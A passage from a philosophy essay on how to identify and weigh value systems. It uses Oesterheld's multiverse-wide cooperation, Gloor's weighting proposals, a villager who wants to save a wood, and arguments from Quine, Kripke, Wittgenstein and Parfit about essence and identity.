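Compromise between value systems can raise the same problem on a larger scale. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes a compromise between parties who never meet. It starts from a game by Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people each choose, without communicating, either to give every other player 2 dollars or to take 5 dollars for themselves. If everyone takes, each gets 5 dollars, and if everyone gives, each gets 19 × 2 = 38 dollars. Whatever the others do, a player gets 5 dollars more by taking. But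 if she knows that the others think very much as she does, her decision to give is evidence that they will give too.

Oesterheld argues that we may be in a similar position. If the universe is large enough, it probably contains agents who reason as we do but want different things. If we promote their values when we give up little by doing so, we gain evidence that they are doing the same for ours. The argument relies on some controversial assumptions. It assumes that such evidence can be a reason to act, but many decision theorists hold that only the effects of a choice count, and our choices have no effect on those agents. It also assumes that agents can share our way of reasoning without sharing our values.

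Oesterheld thinks all the agents should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to benefit fully from the compromise, so somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose that 40 villagers want houses, 30 want Alder Wood kept and 30 want Birch Wood kept. If every value system gets an equal weight, the 60 who want a wood kept get half the total weight when we count them as one system and two thirds when we count them as two. If we weight each system by its number of supporters, they get 60% either way.

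Lukas Gloor suggests weights of this second kind in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk blog post that he calls highly speculative. (MSR is short for multiverse-wide superrationality, Oesterheld's name for the idea.) Gloor would include only value systems found on Earth, and weight them by how many of their supporters take MSR seriously and how much influence those people have. He would then flatten the distribution to correct for founder effects (the lasting influence of whoever happened to start a group) and other accidents of history. If a movement's first members had cared about something else, many of its present members might too.

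We can't say what a historical accident distorted in people's values until we know whether the particular thing they favor is part of what they value. Suppose that of 100 villagers who love woods, 80 want Alder Wood kept and 20 want Birch Wood kept, only because the first settlers happened to build at the Alder Wood end of the valley. If the settlers were equally likely to have built at the other end, we might correct the figures to 50 and 50, or part of the way, to 65 and 35. But perhaps each villager wants to keep the wood of her own childhood. Then all 100 have the same value, the settlers only determined which wood it applies to, and there is nothing to correct.

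To estimate how popular a value system would have been in another history, we also have to decide what would count as the same value system there. If nobody had settled the valley, nobody would love Alder Wood. On a strict standard, Mara's value would therefore be extremely rare across possible histories, as would every other attachment to a particular place or person, but it might be very common if any love of an old place counts. Every value also has some history behind it, so after correcting for the settlers, we could correct for the invention of farming or the evolution of parental love. Gloor proposes using surveys of people's moral intuitions, but the respondents grew up in this history too.

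The purpose of the distinction does give some guidance. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, Gloor treats Earth as a sample of what agents elsewhere may care about, much as one randomly chosen television channel probably resembles some of the others. A feature matters for that purpose if it is likely to turn up elsewhere. C, Mara's wish to keep this particular wood and not just one like it, is almost certainly unique to Earth, so someone estimating the values of distant agents can ignore it. Mara's trustees can't ignore it, because they might then spend her money on the wrong wood.

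Oesterheld makes another distinction that makes sense only for his purpose. He thinks the compromise should consider only what agents want for distant places, because almost all the other parties are far away. Many people who would legalise cannabis would be uneasy if their own daughter smoked it. In his view that unease is irrelevant to the compromise, though it would be very relevant to the daughter.

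A preference that arose by accident doesn't always deserve less weight. Gloor describes two brothers sharing a pizza, one of whom is hungrier and likes pizza more. It could just as easily have been the other brother. Before knowing which of them it would be, they might well have agreed to give the hungrier one the larger share, so the accident doesn't weaken his claim to it.

In this kind of compromise, Mara would have a special reason not to call other people's values accidents, since agents who reason as she does would presumably treat her values the same way. The temptation is obvious, though. Oesterheld imagines a mother who reasons that everyone would put her son first if they only spent as much time with him as she has. Mara might similarly decide that the demand for houses is a passing fashion and that people who think clearly come to love woods.

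### Essences and the cycling mathematician

C seems essential for the trustees but incidental for someone estimating what distant agents want. A believer in real essences can accept this and still think there is a right answer. Gold's atomic number is irrelevant to some of its uses, but that number still makes it gold and helps explain its colour, density and reactivity. Likewise, a few of Mara's commitments may explain the rest, whether or not anyone has a use for the explanation. This view makes good sense of the idea that Mara can be wrong about her own values, and that a developer who describes her as fond of greenery has missed something.

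But value systems are probably not as orderly as gold. Oesterheld suggests that people's preferences evolved separately to serve different functions, so they are unlikely to form a coherent whole. If he is right, there may be no small set of commitments that explains the others.

W. V. Quine doubted that anything has an essence apart from how we describe it. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines someone saying that mathematicians are necessarily rational but not necessarily two-legged, and that cyclists are necessarily two-legged but not necessarily rational. He then asks whether a man who is both a mathematician and a cyclist is necessarily rational and only accidentally two-legged, or the reverse. Quine thought the question made no sense unless we had first chosen to group the man with the mathematicians or with the cyclists.

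We can describe Mara in two ways as well. As a conservationist, she must want wild places preserved, and it is an accident that her favourite is in her own village. As a loyal villager, she must care about what belongs to the village, and it is an accident that this includes a wood. If Quine is right, neither description captures what her values really are.

Defenders of essence reply that the puzzle depends on an ambiguity. Even if it were necessary that all cyclists have two legs, any particular cyclist could still have lost a leg and not been a cyclist. So the puzzle shows that we can't infer a man's essence from the labels that apply to him, but it doesn't show that he has no essence. Saul Kripke added that ordinary people could point at Richard Nixon and say that he might have lost the election, and that only a philosopher would answer that this depends on whether we describe him as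 Nixon or as the winner.

Kripke's reply works less well for value systems. People have firm opinions about what could have happened to Nixon because they can easily keep track of one man through different possibilities. They have had much less practice doing this with a value system, and the earlier tests showed that their opinions about it often conflict.

### Clusters, webs and gaps

On a cluster view, a value system can have a nature even if no single feature is necessary to it. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that board games, card games and ball games seem to have no one feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways. Perhaps an agent shares Mara's value system by having enough of its typical features, such as loving this wood, loving old woods in general, giving up money for them, grieving when they are damaged and disliking waste.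 On this view, people can lose almost any one of their values without losing the whole system, as they seem able to do.

It also gives the natural verdict about Tracy, since the 98 versions of prioritarianism are so alike that we could count them as one theory. But as the extra weight for the badly off gets smaller, prioritarianism gradually turns into utilitarianism, so a broad enough cluster would include utilitarianism, which Tracy thinks is wrong. The view has the same weakness in Mara's case. If any three of the five features are enough, one person might qualify with the first three and another with the last three, and they would share only one feature. The view also provides no way to choose the features or the number required.

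Quine's own picture of belief suggests a different approach. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) compares our beliefs to a web. We could revise any of them, but revising one near the centre would force us to change many others. The same is true of values if we measure how central a value is by how many of the agent's other attitudes would lose their point without it. This measure concerns reasons, not causes. By this measure too, Mara's love of the wood is much more central than her dislike of gold lettering on gravestones. If she stopped loving the wood, for example, much of her pride in the village would lose its point.

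This avoids forcing a yes or no where there seem to be only degrees. But for some purposes we need a yes or no. The trustees must either follow Mara's old instructions or set them aside. A value can also be precious but isolated. A man may love a brother he hasn't seen for thirty years, and have arranged nothing in his life around him. And we can't measure how central a value is without deciding how to count attitudes, which is the same trouble Mara had with the three versions of consequentialism. If we divide her pride in the village into pride in its school, its church and its cricket team, the wood may seem less central than before, though she hasn't changed.

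The remaining possibility is that some questions about value systems have no answer. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Is it the same club, or another one just like it? If the old club had no rule about this, the question may have no answer, even though we know everything that happened.

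This fits Mara's position before she had thought about the root and the trunks. It also fits people whose considered values depend on the order in which they meet the arguments. Oesterheld cites a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of the examples affected even philosophers' judgments about thought experiments. But "there is no answer" is easy to say about any hard question, and sometimes it means only that nobody has looked. Before saying it about Mara, we should at least ask her what she would do if someone offered to move the root. Nor do a few unanswerable questions show that all of them are unanswerable. There may be no exact number of hairs that separates the bald from the rest, but some men are certainly bald, and Mara and the developer certainly want different things for the wood.

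### Does anything go?

Even if the line depends on our purpose, it doesn't follow that we can put it wherever we like. A jeweller has no reason to distinguish uranium-235 from uranium-238, while an engineer who makes reactor fuel has a very good one. Their purposes determine which differences they need to record, but not how much of each isotope is in the sample.

The same is true of Mara. Suppose the developer wants her to withdraw her objection, and decides that for his purposes she just values greenery. He offers to put gardens on the roofs, and she refuses. He was wrong about what she would accept, even though he chose the description to suit his purpose. Gloor's correction could fail in a similar way. Someone who dismissed all attachment to particular places as an accident of human history would be making a prediction about agents elsewhere that could be false even if we never found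 out.

A description can also serve a bad purpose well. If the developer only wants to persuade the council that Mara's objection is trivial, "she likes greenery" may be just what he needs, but we can still object that he is misleading the council. Similarly, if the trustees chose to read her instructions as a wish to support trees in general so that they could sell the wood at a profit, we could object that they were supposed to carry out her wishes, not suit themselves.

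Some differences matter for almost any purpose. Anyone who wants to spend Mara's money as she would wish, predict her vote or bargain with her needs to know whether she wants the wood kept or felled. An essentialist and a follower of Quine would both tell the trustees not to sell. The essentialist would say the difference matters for so many purposes because it belongs to the nature of her values, and the follower of Quine would say it does because people's purposes have a lot in common.
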